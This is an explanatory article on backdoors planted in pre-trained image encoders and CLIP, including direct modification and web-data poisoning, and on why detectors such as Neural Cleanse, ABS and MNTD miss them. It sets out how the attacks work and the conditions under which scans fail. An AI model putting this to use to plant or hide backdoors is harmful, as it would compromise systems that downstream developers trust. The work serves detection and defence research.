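# Why backdoor detectors built for classifiers fail on pre-trained encoders and zero-shot models

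## How a backdoor sits in an encoder

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a small patch in the corner of a photograph or a faint change over the whole picture. The network works normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort each picture into one of a fixed list of classes, and the best-known detectors depend on that list. Many vision systems now start from a pre-trained encoder, which has no such list.

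### Encoders and embeddings

An encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a vector called its embedding. It outputs no class. The embedding is useful because of where it lies relative to others, since pictures of similar things receive embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, took 1,024 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found an average similarity of about 0.22 on a clean encoder. Images of one class tend to cluster, and the clusters lie apart.

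Encoders acquire this arrangement through self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels. The saving is large. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of its model of that name, the ImageNet photo collection took more than 25,000 workers to label 14 million images. Contrastive learning, the leading kind of self-supervised learning for images, replaces the labels with comparisons between the images themselves. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, explain it with SimCLR, a popular version. For every image in a batch, SimCLR makes two altered copies, or views, by operations such as random cropping and blurring. The encoder embeds each view, and a small extra network maps the embedding to a vector z. For two views i and j of the same image, training minimises

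ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where k runs over every view in the batch except i, and the constant τ, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss falls as two views of one image move together and views of different images move apart.

CLIP applies the same idea to pictures and text. It has two encoders, one for images and one for captions, that share an embedding space. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. In a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between the embeddings of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N × (N − 1) mismatched ones. The embedding of a dog photograph therefore ends up near that of the caption "a photo of a dog".

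There are two common ways to get a class from an embedding. A developer with labelled pictures can compute their embeddings and train a classifier head on them. The head is a layer or small network that turns an embedding into scores for a fixed list of classes. The encoder and head together form a downstream classifier. If the encoder stays frozen and the head is very simple, typically one linear layer, researchers call it a linear probe.

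With CLIP the developer can skip the training and write one caption per class. The predicted class is the one whose caption has the most similar embedding,

ŷ = argmax_c sim(f(x), g(t_c)),

where f is the image encoder, g the text encoder and t_c the caption for class c. This is zero-shot classification. OpenAI describes the text encoder's output as a linear classifier over CLIP's image embeddings: the caption embeddings do the work of a head's weights, and the developer supplies only the class names. The convenience can cost a good deal of accuracy. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, Jia and colleagues measured 82.36% for CLIP with a trained head and 29.83% for CLIP used zero-shot.

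Developers usually start from an encoder that somebody else trained. OpenAI's best CLIP model of 2021 took two weeks to train on 256 GPUs, which is more computing power than most developers have. They download an encoder instead, including any flaws in it.

### From a label to a region of embedding space

In a classifier, a backdoor ties the trigger to a label. The attacker picks a class, say "truck", and the classifier outputs it for any picture with the trigger. An encoder has no list of classes, so its backdoor ties the trigger to a region of embedding space. The label comes later, from a head or a set of captions that somebody else chose. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, describe this as a difficulty for the attacker, who can influence only the embedding and must then hope that the downstream classifier misclassifies the picture.

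Feng and colleagues illustrate the result with a picture of a ship. The attacker chooses an attack target, which may be a photograph of a truck or the caption "a photo of truck". The developer then trains a linear probe on the backdoored encoder, using clean data. The probe labels the picture "ship" when it is clean and "truck" when it contains the trigger. The same thing happens in the zero-shot case, without a probe. The clean picture's embedding is closest to the ship caption, but adding the trigger moves it closer to the truck caption.

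Three properties describe an encoder of the BadEncoder type. Here, f is the clean encoder, f′ is the backdoored one, x is an ordinary image, x* is the same image with the trigger, and r is the target image.

1. Clean inputs keep their embeddings: f′(x) ≈ f(x). The clean ship stays among the ships, and downstream accuracy hardly moves.
2. The target keeps its embedding: f′(r) ≈ f(r). The truck photograph stays among the trucks.
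3. Triggered inputs land near the target: f′(x*) ≈ f′(r), whatever x shows.

The convergence of triggered inputs is easy to measure if the trigger is known. Feng and colleagues found that adding the trigger to images raised the average similarity between their embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99 on a backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 on a clean one. They call the region where the triggered embeddings gather a "dense area".

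The target has to stay in place because the attacker does not assign the label: triggered images receive whatever label the downstream classifier gives to the target's neighbourhood. Jia and colleagues made backdoored encoders with three different truck photographs as targets and trained a downstream classifier on each, using STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's chosen label, was 99.73% with one photograph, but 11.64% and 0.23% with the other two. The downstream classifiers had misclassified those two photographs, so the triggered images went to the wrong class too.

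Sometimes the downstream task has no class for the backdoor's target. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues used "truck" as the target class during pre-training and then tested on a downstream dataset without that class. Triggered images tended to be classified as "bus", "pickup truck" or "train". Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) saw similar spillover in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, which used Rottweiler as the target class on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The five classes that gained the most wrongly labelled images were all dog breeds, including Rottweiler. A backdoor that worked through labels would not be expected to spread its errors across similar breeds.

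Li and colleagues also tested the difference directly. For each triggered image, they found the 100 nearest neighbours in embedding space and counted how many belonged to the target class. As they strengthened the trigger, this share rose to 100% and then fell to zero, and the ASR rose and fell in the same way with a lag. In an ordinary supervised classifier with a backdoor, the ASR climbed to about 100% and stayed there, so the attack's success did not depend on triggered images being close to the target class's images. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) likewise place these backdoors in the geometry of the embeddings and note that they carry over to many downstream tasks.

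### The fault is inherited

A careful developer with clean data still inherits the backdoor, because it is in the encoder. Jia and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 on OpenAI's released CLIP image encoder, without changing the text encoder or interfering with the downstream training. They ran the attack on three datasets, both with a trained head and zero-shot, using one target class and one target image each time. The target class sometimes differed between the two uses. For GTSRB, it was the priority sign with a trained head and the stop sign zero-shot. The third dataset, SVHN, consists of digits from photographs of house numbers. All figures are percentages, and the "baseline" is the share of triggered images that are classified as the target class when the encoder is clean.

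| Use of CLIP | Dataset | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder | Baseline | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | GTSRB | 82.36 | 82.14 | 5.37 | 99.33 |
| Trained head | STL-10 | 97.09 | 96.69 | 10.00 | 99.81 |
| Trained head | SVHN | 70.60 | 70.27 | 20.79 | 99.99 |
| Zero-shot | GTSRB | 29.83 | 29.84 | 1.96 | 99.82 |
| Zero-shot | STL-10 | 94.60 | 92.80 | 10.08 | 99.96 |
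| Zero-shot | SVHN | 11.73 | 11.16 | 53.55 | 100.00 |

The zero-shot evidence is more convincing for STL-10 than for SVHN. On SVHN, the clean model is right 11.73% of the time, about what guessing among ten digits would give, and it already puts more than half of the triggered images in the target class, so an ASR of 100% means little. On STL-10, the clean model works well, and its baseline of 10.08% is roughly what one expects when "truck" is one of ten classes. The backdoor raises that figure to 99.96% and lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, the largest loss in the table. A user without a clean copy of the model to compare against would be unlikely to notice.

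One encoder can also pass on several backdoors at once. In a separate test, Jia and colleagues used a smaller encoder they had trained on CIFAR-10 to target GTSRB, SVHN and STL-10 together, with a different trigger for each. The ASRs were 93.35%, 100% and 100%, respectively.

### Attackers with and without control of training

These results assume an attacker who can modify the encoder directly. Jia and colleagues consider two such attackers, a provider who plants the backdoor before release and a third party who alters a clean encoder and republishes it. Other attackers have no access to the model and instead put images on the web for someone to collect as training data.

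Carlini and Terzis studied this weaker attacker for CLIP-style models. With 300 poisoned examples among 3 million image–caption pairs (0.01%), the model gave triggered images the attacker's label about half the time in zero-shot use. Saha and colleagues did the same for encoders that learn from images alone, in an attack now known as SSL-Backdoor. They poisoned 0.5% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet and counted how many triggered test images a linear probe wrongly assigned to the target class. The average count over ten targets rose from about 23 with a clean encoder to 461 with a backdoored one when the training method was MoCo v2, and from about 15 to 1,442 when it was BYOL. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

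CTRL, an attack by Li and colleagues, poisons up to 1% of the unlabelled data. Its trigger is a faint change over the whole image, whereas SSL-Backdoor uses a visible patch. With SimCLR training, CTRL reached an ASR of 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 20.4% on the ImageNet subset, compared with 33.2% and 10.2% for SSL-Backdoor.

Poisoning through the web thus tends to give a weaker backdoor than direct control of the encoder, and the embeddings seem to reflect this. In Carlini and Terzis's poisoned model, two images with the trigger had a typical similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for two ordinary images. That is far above normal but below the 0.99 that Feng and colleagues measured. Comparing 0.78 with 0.99 is rough because the models and data differ, but it is a reason not to assume that every backdoored encoder maps its triggered images to almost a single point. Carlini and Terzis also found that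 a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification and fail with a linear probe, and they had no explanation for this.

### What a defender may lack

Someone who downloads an encoder and wants to check it for a backdoor may have little information to work with. The encoder comes without a classifier head, and in zero-shot use nobody trains one.

A defender checking the encoder may also have no labels. The encoder learned without any, and the defender may not know which tasks others will use it for, let alone which class or image the attacker targeted. Feng and colleagues assume the defender knows nothing about the attack target.

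The pre-training data may also be unavailable or too large to inspect. Saha and colleagues say they are sure that nobody checked the billion public Instagram images used to train the encoder SEER for poisoned ones. Even Jia and colleagues, who attacked CLIP, had no access to its 400 million image-text pairs and used the CIFAR-10 training images instead.

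## What classifier detectors compute and what they need

The best-known backdoor detectors assume access to many things that the user of an encoder lacks. Feng and colleagues discuss three of them, Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, when they explain why encoders need their own detector. All three date from 2019, and each tests a finished classifier as a whole for a backdoor. Researchers call this model-level detection, as opposed to checking single inputs for a trigger or searching a training set for poisoned images.

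### Neural Cleanse

A trigger sends pictures to the target class whatever they show. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, turn this property into a measurement. Moving all pictures into an ordinary class takes a large change to the pixels, because the change has to override the pictures' own content. Moving them into the target class takes no more than the trigger. Let δᵢ be the smallest change that moves every picture into class i, t the target class and |T| the size of the trigger. Then

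δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other class i.

The left-hand inequality holds for any trigger that works on all pictures. The right-hand one rests on Wang and colleagues' assumption that attackers will keep the trigger small to avoid notice. The defender knows neither t nor the trigger, so Neural Cleanse estimates δ for every class and looks for a value far below the rest.

The estimates come from trigger inversion, which means searching by optimisation for the smallest pattern that produces backdoor-like behaviour. The search has two unknowns, a pattern Δ of coloured pixels and a mask m that determines how much of the pattern shows. Stamping them on an image x gives

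x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the image keeps its own colour, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. Because the mask can also take values in between, gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, can adjust it in small steps. For a class y, the search solves

min over m and Δ: ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|, for x in X.

Here f is the classifier and X is a set of clean images. The loss ℓ is large when f assigns the stamped images to a class other than y. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers, and λ controls how strongly the search penalizes a larger mask. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that f classifies more than 99% of the stamped images as y. Mask sizes are comparable across classes because every class has to meet this same threshold.

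On a traffic-sign classifier whose trigger was a white 4 × 4 square (16 pixels), Neural Cleanse's search for the target class returned a mask of size 14.71 in the same place. But on a face classifier with a trigger of size 3,481, the search found one of size 311 elsewhere in the picture, and it set off the backdoor about as well as the original. Neural Cleanse thus measures the smallest change that moves inputs into a class, which need not be the attacker's trigger.

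### The Anomaly Index

A classifier with N classes needs N searches, which produce mask sizes s₁, …, s_N. Neural Cleanse decides whether one of them is an outlier with the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly disturb:

MAD = medianⱼ |sⱼ − median(s)|

Anomaly Index of class i = |sᵢ − median(s)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

For normally distributed data, 1.4826 × MAD equals the standard deviation, so the index is the number of standard deviations from the median. Wang and colleagues treat a class as infected if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

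In an invented example, a ten-class classifier has masks of size 20, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73 and 75. The median is 67, halfway between 66 and 68. The masks' distances from the median, in the same order, are 47, 7, 5, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the median of these distances is 4.5. The class with the mask of 20 scores 47 / (1.4826 × 4.5) ≈ 7.0, far above the threshold. No other class scores more than 1.2.

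Without that class, and with the other nine unchanged, the median moves to 68 and the MAD falls to 3. The smallest remaining mask, 60, scores 8 / (1.4826 × 3) ≈ 1.8, so the classifier passes the test because all the evidence was in the tenth class. A defender faces much the same situation when the downstream task has no class for the attack target, and Feng and colleagues saw Neural Cleanse miss an encoder's backdoor in such classifiers. Real cases may be less clear-cut, because the classifier tends to assign triggered images to classes similar to the target, and the masks for those classes may shrink too.

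The other classes also affect the index by determining what mask size counts as normal. With only two classes, both mask sizes are equally far from their median, so each class scores 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67 regardless of mask size, and the test can never flag a two-class model. Most of the classes must also be free of backdoors. On the traffic-sign classifier, Wang and colleagues found that detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor of their own.

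Within these limits, the method worked well on its intended classifiers. Wang and colleagues tested it on six backdoored models that classified handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces, and on their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. In two of the face classifiers, the method also flagged uninfected classes, 23 in one and one in the other, but it still correctly identified both models as backdoored.

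The scan time grows with the number of classes. For one face classifier that distinguished 1,283 people, the full scan took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per person. Stopping every search early, then finishing only those for the most suspicious classes and a random sample for comparison, cut this to 1.3 hours.

### ABS

In *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation), Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) look for the backdoor inside the network. They assume that a successful backdoor affects individual neurons, so that when such a neuron's activation falls within a certain range, the classifier outputs the target class almost regardless of the other neurons.

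To find neurons like this, the defender runs a clean image through the classifier and records the activations. ABS then varies the activation v of one neuron while holding the rest of its layer at the recorded values. This gives a curve Zᵢ(v) for each class i, showing how the class's score changes with v. In a small example by Liu and colleagues, a clean image gives the neuron an activation of 20 and the class "car" a score of 0.1. Raising the activation to 70 raises the score to 1.2, which is enough to change the output to "car".

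ABS samples points along each curve, adding more where the curve bends, instead of computing the curve exactly. Exact computation is possible because the curves consist of straight segments in the networks under study, but the worst-case work grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Plenty of harmless neurons also raise the score of some class. A neuron that detects wings, for example, will favour "airplane". ABS therefore compares the effect across images and across classes. For neuron n and class i, it computes the rise in the score on each image x that does not already belong to class i, and keeps the smallest:

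lift(n, i) = min over x of [ max over v of Zᵢ(v) − Zᵢ(v₀) ],

where v₀ is the activation that the image itself produced. A compromised neuron should lift the target class on every image, whereas an ordinary neuron may lift it a lot on one image and hardly at all on another. ABS then ranks the neurons by the difference between their largest lift and their second-largest. In one CIFAR-10 classifier, a harmless neuron raised two classes by similar amounts, which suggests that it stood for a feature common to both. The subtraction gives such neurons a low rank.

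ABS tries to reconstruct a trigger for each of the ten highest-ranked neurons. Like Neural Cleanse, it optimises a mask and a pattern, but it does so to raise the activation of the suspect neuron while leaving the other neurons in its layer unchanged. It also keeps the mask as small as possible. This step eliminates most of the remaining harmless neurons, because they share inputs with their neighbours and no pattern can raise one of them alone to the required level.

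ABS tests each reconstructed trigger on clean images held back from the search. The attack success rate of reverse-engineered trojan triggers (REASR) is the share of these images that the trigger causes the classifier to assign to the suspected class. Liu and colleagues call a classifier backdoored if the REASR of a suspect neuron is an outlier among the scores of 100 randomly chosen neurons. Feng and colleagues use a fixed cut-off of 0.88 in their work on encoders.

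Liu and colleagues scanned 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, using one image per class. For image classifiers, the reported REASRs were between 90% and 100% with a backdoor and at most 80% without one, so a cut-off of 88% separates the two groups. The same cut-off would miss one backdoored object detector, a network that locates things in a picture, which scored 77% while its clean counterpart scored 5%.

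Some of the clean classifiers scored close to the backdoored ones. A few trained on CIFAR-10 reached 80%, and some of the "triggers" that ABS reconstructed from high-scoring clean models resembled antlers. Most of the deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and these classifiers relied on them so heavily that they classified other pictures as deer when antlers were stamped on them, which is much like a backdoor even though no attacker was involved.

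In the same experiments, Neural Cleanse appeared weak even on classifiers. On the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models that Liu and colleagues trained, it detected 60% to 78% of pixel-trigger backdoors when given the full training set and 7% to 33% when given one image per class. The corresponding figures for ABS were 98% to 100%. The comparison favors ABS because its "detection rate" is an average of REASR scores, whereas the rate for Neural Cleanse is the share of backdoored models in which it found the target class.

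Detection also depends on trigger size. Most of the triggers covered about 6% of the image. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image and none that covered more than 6%. Wang and colleagues reported higher limits on other tasks, 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for one face classifier. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since images need larger changes to move from one ordinary class to another when a task has many classes.

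ABS also assumes that the trigger works on images of nearly any class and that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. An attack can violate either assumption. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor spread over several interacting neurons might escape their search.

### MNTD

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which does not search for a trigger. The defender trains many shadow models, some with backdoors and some without, and then trains another network, the meta-classifier, to tell the two groups apart.

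In the main experiments, the defender trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models for each task. All performed the same task as the suspect classifier. The defender randomly varied the trigger's shape, position and transparency, and the target class, across the backdoored models so that the meta-classifier would not learn to recognise only one attack. The shadow models can be poor classifiers. The defender had 2% of the original training data, and on CIFAR-10 the clean shadow models were 39.31% accurate, compared with 61.34% for the clean models under examination.

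A meta-classifier cannot take a whole network as its input, so MNTD describes each model by its answers to a fixed set of queries. For k query inputs x₁, …, x_k, the description of a model f is

R(f) = [ f(x₁) ‖ f(x₂) ‖ … ‖ f(x_k) ],

where f(x) is the list of class scores and ‖ means joining the lists end to end. With 10 queries and 10 classes, this gives 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a small network with parameters θ, turns them into one score for how likely the model is to have a backdoor.

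The choice of queries is important because backdoored models behave like clean ones on most inputs. Xu and colleagues start from random noise and improve the queries together with the meta-classifier:

min over θ and x₁, …, x_k: Σᵢ L(META(R(fᵢ); θ), bᵢ).

Here fᵢ is a shadow model, bᵢ is 1 if it has a backdoor and 0 if it does not, and L is the meta-classifier's error. The optimisation adjusts the pixels of the queries to make the outputs of backdoored and clean shadow models differ as much as possible. This requires access to the internals of the shadow models, which the defender owns. From the suspect classifier, the defender needs only the outputs for the ten finished queries.

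AUROC measures how well a detector's score separates backdoored models from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MNTD averaged over 0.97 across tasks with images, speech, electricity readings and film reviews. On CIFAR-10 it reached 0.92 for small patches and 0.95 for patterns blended over the whole picture. Neural Cleanse scored only 0.54 and 0.57 on the same CIFAR-10 models, but between 0.90 and 0.97 on handwritten digits and spoken commands. Since Neural Cleanse does little better than chance even on some classifiers, its failure on an encoder is not always due to the encoder.

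MNTD also found backdoors that have no single target class. In an "all-to-all" backdoor, the trigger makes the model assign each picture to the class after its own, so no class has an unusually small mask. Neural Cleanse scored near chance on these models, with an AUROC of about 0.52 on both digits and CIFAR-10, while MNTD scored above 0.98.

Xu and colleagues also ran a test closer to the situation with encoders, using "latent" backdoors, which lie dormant in a pre-trained model until a user fine-tunes it for a particular task. MNTD detected them with an AUROC of 0.99 on digits and 0.93 on CIFAR-10, and Neural Cleanse reached 0.95 and 0.84. These detectors can therefore detect some inherited backdoors. But the attacker had prepared the backdoor for the user's task, and Xu and colleagues scanned the models after fine-tuning, when the models had class outputs for that task.

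Other detectors from the same period did equally well on classifiers. *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (2020) reports an AUROC close to 1 on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, 0.96 on traffic signs, and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced 200-class version of ImageNet.

### Which requirements a bare encoder meets

The table lists what each of the three methods needs in the main experiments of its original paper. A "bare" encoder is only the file of weights.

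| Requirement | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MNTD | Does a bare encoder supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of classes | Yes, one search per class | Yes, to compare the lift across classes | Yes, the same list for all shadow models | No |
| Class scores | Yes | Yes | Yes, for ten queries | No, only an embedding |
| Clean samples | Yes, a labelled set | Yes, at least one per class | Yes, a small labelled set to train shadow models | No |
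| Population of comparable models | No | No | Yes, 4,096 shadow models | No |
| Access to weights and activations | Yes | Yes | Only for the shadow models | Yes, if the user can download it |

The missing list of classes is the most serious gap for Neural Cleanse. Without it, there is no y to put into the objective and no set of mask sizes to compare. ABS can still vary a neuron's activation inside an encoder and measure how the embedding changes, but it cannot apply its ranking rule, which subtracts the lift of one class from the lift of another.

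The searches in Neural Cleanse and ABS would not work as intended if they treated an embedding's coordinates as class scores. A classifier has one score for each possible target, so the defender can try them all. With an encoder, the attacker can choose any image as the target, and all the coordinates together make up that image's embedding. Increasing a single coordinate would not normally produce it.

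MNTD could take embeddings more easily, because a meta-classifier accepts any vectors of a fixed length. But embeddings, unlike class scores, need not correspond from one model to the next. The third score means "bird" in every classifier that uses the standard order of the CIFAR-10 classes. The SimCLR loss depends only on the angles between vectors, which stay the same when the whole space is rotated, so two equally good encoders can give the same picture very different coordinates.

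Clean samples are easier to replace, at least for classifiers. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the training set with half of the test images. Xu and colleagues trained the shadow models on different data. With another collection of handwritten digits, the AUROC stayed at about 0.99. With Tiny-ImageNet pictures in place of CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for patches and from 0.95 to 0.94 for blended patterns. To make this substitution work, however, they hand-picked ten Tiny-ImageNet classes to match those of CIFAR-10.

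Liu and colleagues also tried ABS with no real images. They synthesised one picture per class by optimising it to raise that class's score, and REASR was at least 80% for 20 of 23 backdoored models. They caution that this does not show that ABS works without data in general. Both workarounds also need the list of classes, and the synthetic pictures need the class scores as well, so neither works on a bare encoder without modification.

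Whether it is practical to train a population of comparable models depends on how long each one takes. For handwritten digits, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train and the whole preparation took about 14 hours, after which MNTD could check a suspect model in under 3 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues found that 256 shadow models already gave good results, and that the shadow models need not share the suspect model's architecture. On a dogs-versus-cats task, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.90 for architectures that were not used to train the meta-classifier. Encoders take far longer to train. Feng and colleagues give a figure of 48 hours for one backdoored encoder, so training 2,048 of them one after another would take more than eleven years.

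## Scanning a classifier trained on the suspect encoder

A defender who has only an encoder can build a classifier by collecting labelled pictures for some task and training a head on their embeddings. The defender can then run Neural Cleanse or ABS on the encoder and head together. The combined model has the classes and class scores these detectors need, and the labelled pictures serve as clean samples. It should also inherit any backdoor in the encoder, as downstream classifiers do.

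In published tests, the detectors usually miss the backdoor. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the choice of task, because a defender who doesn't know the attack target may train the head on a task that has no class for it. But the detectors have also failed on tasks that do have the class, and it isn't obvious why a missing class should hide the backdoor.

### Twelve classifiers from six encoders

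Three papers report such scans, all on encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues backdoored one encoder, using a picture of the digit one from SVHN as the target, and trained three heads on it. In *SSL-Cleanse*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) did the same with two encoders, one poisoned with SSL-Backdoor and one with CTRL, both with "airplane" as the target class. Jia and colleagues scanned three classifiers with Neural Cleanse and matched the target to each task. An Anomaly Index above 2 or a REASR above 0.88 counts as a detection.

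| Study | Attack | Task | Does the task have the target class? | Neural Cleanse (Anomaly Index) | ABS (REASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | BadEncoder type | SVHN | Yes | 2.18 (detected) | 1.00 (detected) |
| Feng and colleagues | BadEncoder type | STL-10 | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Feng and colleagues | BadEncoder type | GTSRB | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| Zheng and colleagues | SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 2.05 (detected) | 0.89 (detected) |
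| Zheng and colleagues | SSL-Backdoor | STL-10 | Yes | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| Zheng and colleagues | SSL-Backdoor | GTSRB | No | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| Zheng and colleagues | CTRL | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| Zheng and colleagues | CTRL | STL-10 | Yes | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| Zheng and colleagues | CTRL | GTSRB | No | 1.16 | 0.37 |
| Jia and colleagues | BadEncoder | GTSRB | Yes | 1.940 | Not tested |
| Jia and colleagues | BadEncoder | SVHN | Yes | 1.340 | Not tested |
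| Jia and colleagues | BadEncoder | STL-10 | Yes | 1.251 | Not tested |

Neural Cleanse detected two of the twelve classifiers. Of its ten misses, four were on tasks without the target class and six on tasks with it. ABS scanned nine classifiers and detected the same two. Of its seven misses, four were on tasks without the target class and three on tasks with it.

This count treats STL-10 differently from Zheng and colleagues, who link the misses there to STL-10's only partial overlap with CIFAR-10. The two sets of classes do differ, but both include "airplane", which Jia and colleagues used as a target class on STL-10 with an ASR of 99.73%. The partial overlap therefore can't have removed the class that Neural Cleanse needed to test.

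None of the three papers gives Neural Cleanse or ABS scores for classifiers built on a clean encoder, so the false-alarm rate in this setting is unknown. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) provides a rough reference point, reporting a highest index of 1.32 for a clean CIFAR-10 classifier. Jia and colleagues' scores on SVHN and STL-10, 1.340 and 1.251, are about the same. Their GTSRB score of 1.940 is higher, but GTSRB has 43 classes, and the highest of 43 scores will tend to exceed the highest of ten whether or not there is a backdoor.

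The lack of clean controls also weakens the two detections. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that Neural Cleanse can produce a highly successful trigger for classes that have no backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 example, the trigger looked like an airplane and made the classifier output "airplane". The detected classifier from Zheng and colleagues was also trained on CIFAR-10 and had the same target class. Its index of 2.05 may come from the backdoor, from the natural appearance of airplanes, or from both.

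The ABS score for the same classifier raises a similar doubt. Zheng and colleagues measured attack success rates between 37.95% and 48.32% for SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR-10 across three ways of training the encoder. The trigger that ABS reconstructed worked on 89% of images, about twice as many as the attacker's trigger. ABS may have found a stronger version of that trigger, or it may have found a natural feature like the deer antlers that Liu and colleagues found in clean classifiers.

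An index as close to the threshold as 2.05 can also fall below it by chance. In a hypothetical ten-class case with a median mask size of 60 and a MAD of 8, a mask of size 36 scores 24 / (1.4826 × 8) ≈ 2.02 and counts as a backdoor, while one of size 37 scores 1.94 and passes. Repeating the search from another random start could easily produce that difference of about one pixel.

### When the defender knows the right task

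Feng and colleagues conclude from their three scans that the defender has to know the attack target and the corresponding downstream task, which is hard because one encoder can serve many tasks. They also conclude that the defender needs that task's training data to build the classifier, and the data may be private.

They also ran a larger test in which the detectors had both advantages. The target was again a "one" from SVHN, and they trained SVHN classifiers on ten backdoored encoders with ResNet18 and ResNet34 architectures. ABS detected every backdoor, and Neural Cleanse missed only one, on a ResNet34 encoder. The appendix could also mean ten encoders of each architecture, so Neural Cleanse missed either one in ten or one in twenty.

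This is the best evidence that the workaround can succeed, and it shows that classifier detectors can find a backdoor inherited from an encoder. Xu and colleagues' results on latent backdoors also suggested this. But the test covers only one target class, and all the encoders were backdoored, so a detector that flagged every classifier would have scored perfectly.

The missing clean controls matter more because the dataset is SVHN, which has more ones than any other digit. With a clean encoder, Jia and colleagues' SVHN classifier already assigned 37.53% of triggered images to "one", whereas their STL-10 classifier assigned 10.38% to "truck". If a classifier already favors "one", a small change to the remaining images may be enough to make it label them "one" too. If so, the mask for "one" would also be unusually small in clean SVHN classifiers, and some of the detections would reflect the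 dataset rather than the backdoor. Scanning a few clean SVHN classifiers would settle whether this happens.

### Two results for the same task

Jia and colleagues' score of 1.340 on SVHN is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' 2.18. Both studies used encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, chose a "one" from SVHN as the target, and trained the heads for 500 epochs. Feng and colleagues also made their BadEncoder-type encoders with the code Jia and colleagues had released.

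The resulting classifiers also performed almost identically. For an encoder with an SVHN target, Jia and colleagues report accuracies of 69.32% on SVHN, 75.66% on STL-10 and 82.19% on GTSRB, and Feng and colleagues report 69%, 76% and 82%. The ASR on SVHN was 99.14% in the earlier study and 100% in the later one, so a weak backdoor can't explain the missed detection.

The two studies may have used different classifier heads. Jia and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 neurons, while Feng and colleagues describe a linear probe, which normally means a single linear layer. A more flexible head can draw different boundaries around the same embeddings, and this changes how far images have to move to reach each class. The clean images may have differed too. Jia and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the SVHN test set and ran the public code with its suggested settings.

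Chance could also explain the difference, because each number comes from one scan of one classifier. The 2.18 is unlikely to be a lucky result, since Neural Cleanse detected nearly all of the encoders in the larger test. The 1.340 is more plausibly an unlucky one, comparable to the single miss in that test. Without repeated scans from Jia and colleagues, a real difference in the set-up remains possible. Their result also suggests that SVHN's surplus of ones is not enough to trigger a detection, since their classifier had both the surplus and the backdoor and still passed.

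### Should a missing class hide the backdoor?

The usual explanation for misses on the wrong task is that the scan has no target class to find. It sounds natural, but it conflicts with the way a BadEncoder-type backdoor works. The backdoored encoder f′ gives every triggered image x* nearly the embedding of the target image r. A head h computes its scores from the embedding alone, so

f′(x*) ≈ f′(r) implies h(f′(x*)) ≈ h(f′(r)).

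The right-hand side is one fixed list of scores, and the highest belongs to some class c. A traffic-sign classifier has no class for the digit one, but it still has to assign that picture to one of its 43 signs. Every triggered image should then go to the same sign. The trigger moves all pictures into class c, so the smallest change that does this can be no larger than the trigger:

δ_c ≤ |T|.

Neural Cleanse searches every class in turn, including c, so the person running it doesn't need to know which class the attacker chose or whether the attacker knew about the task. By this argument, the scan should work about as well when the target class is absent as when it is present.

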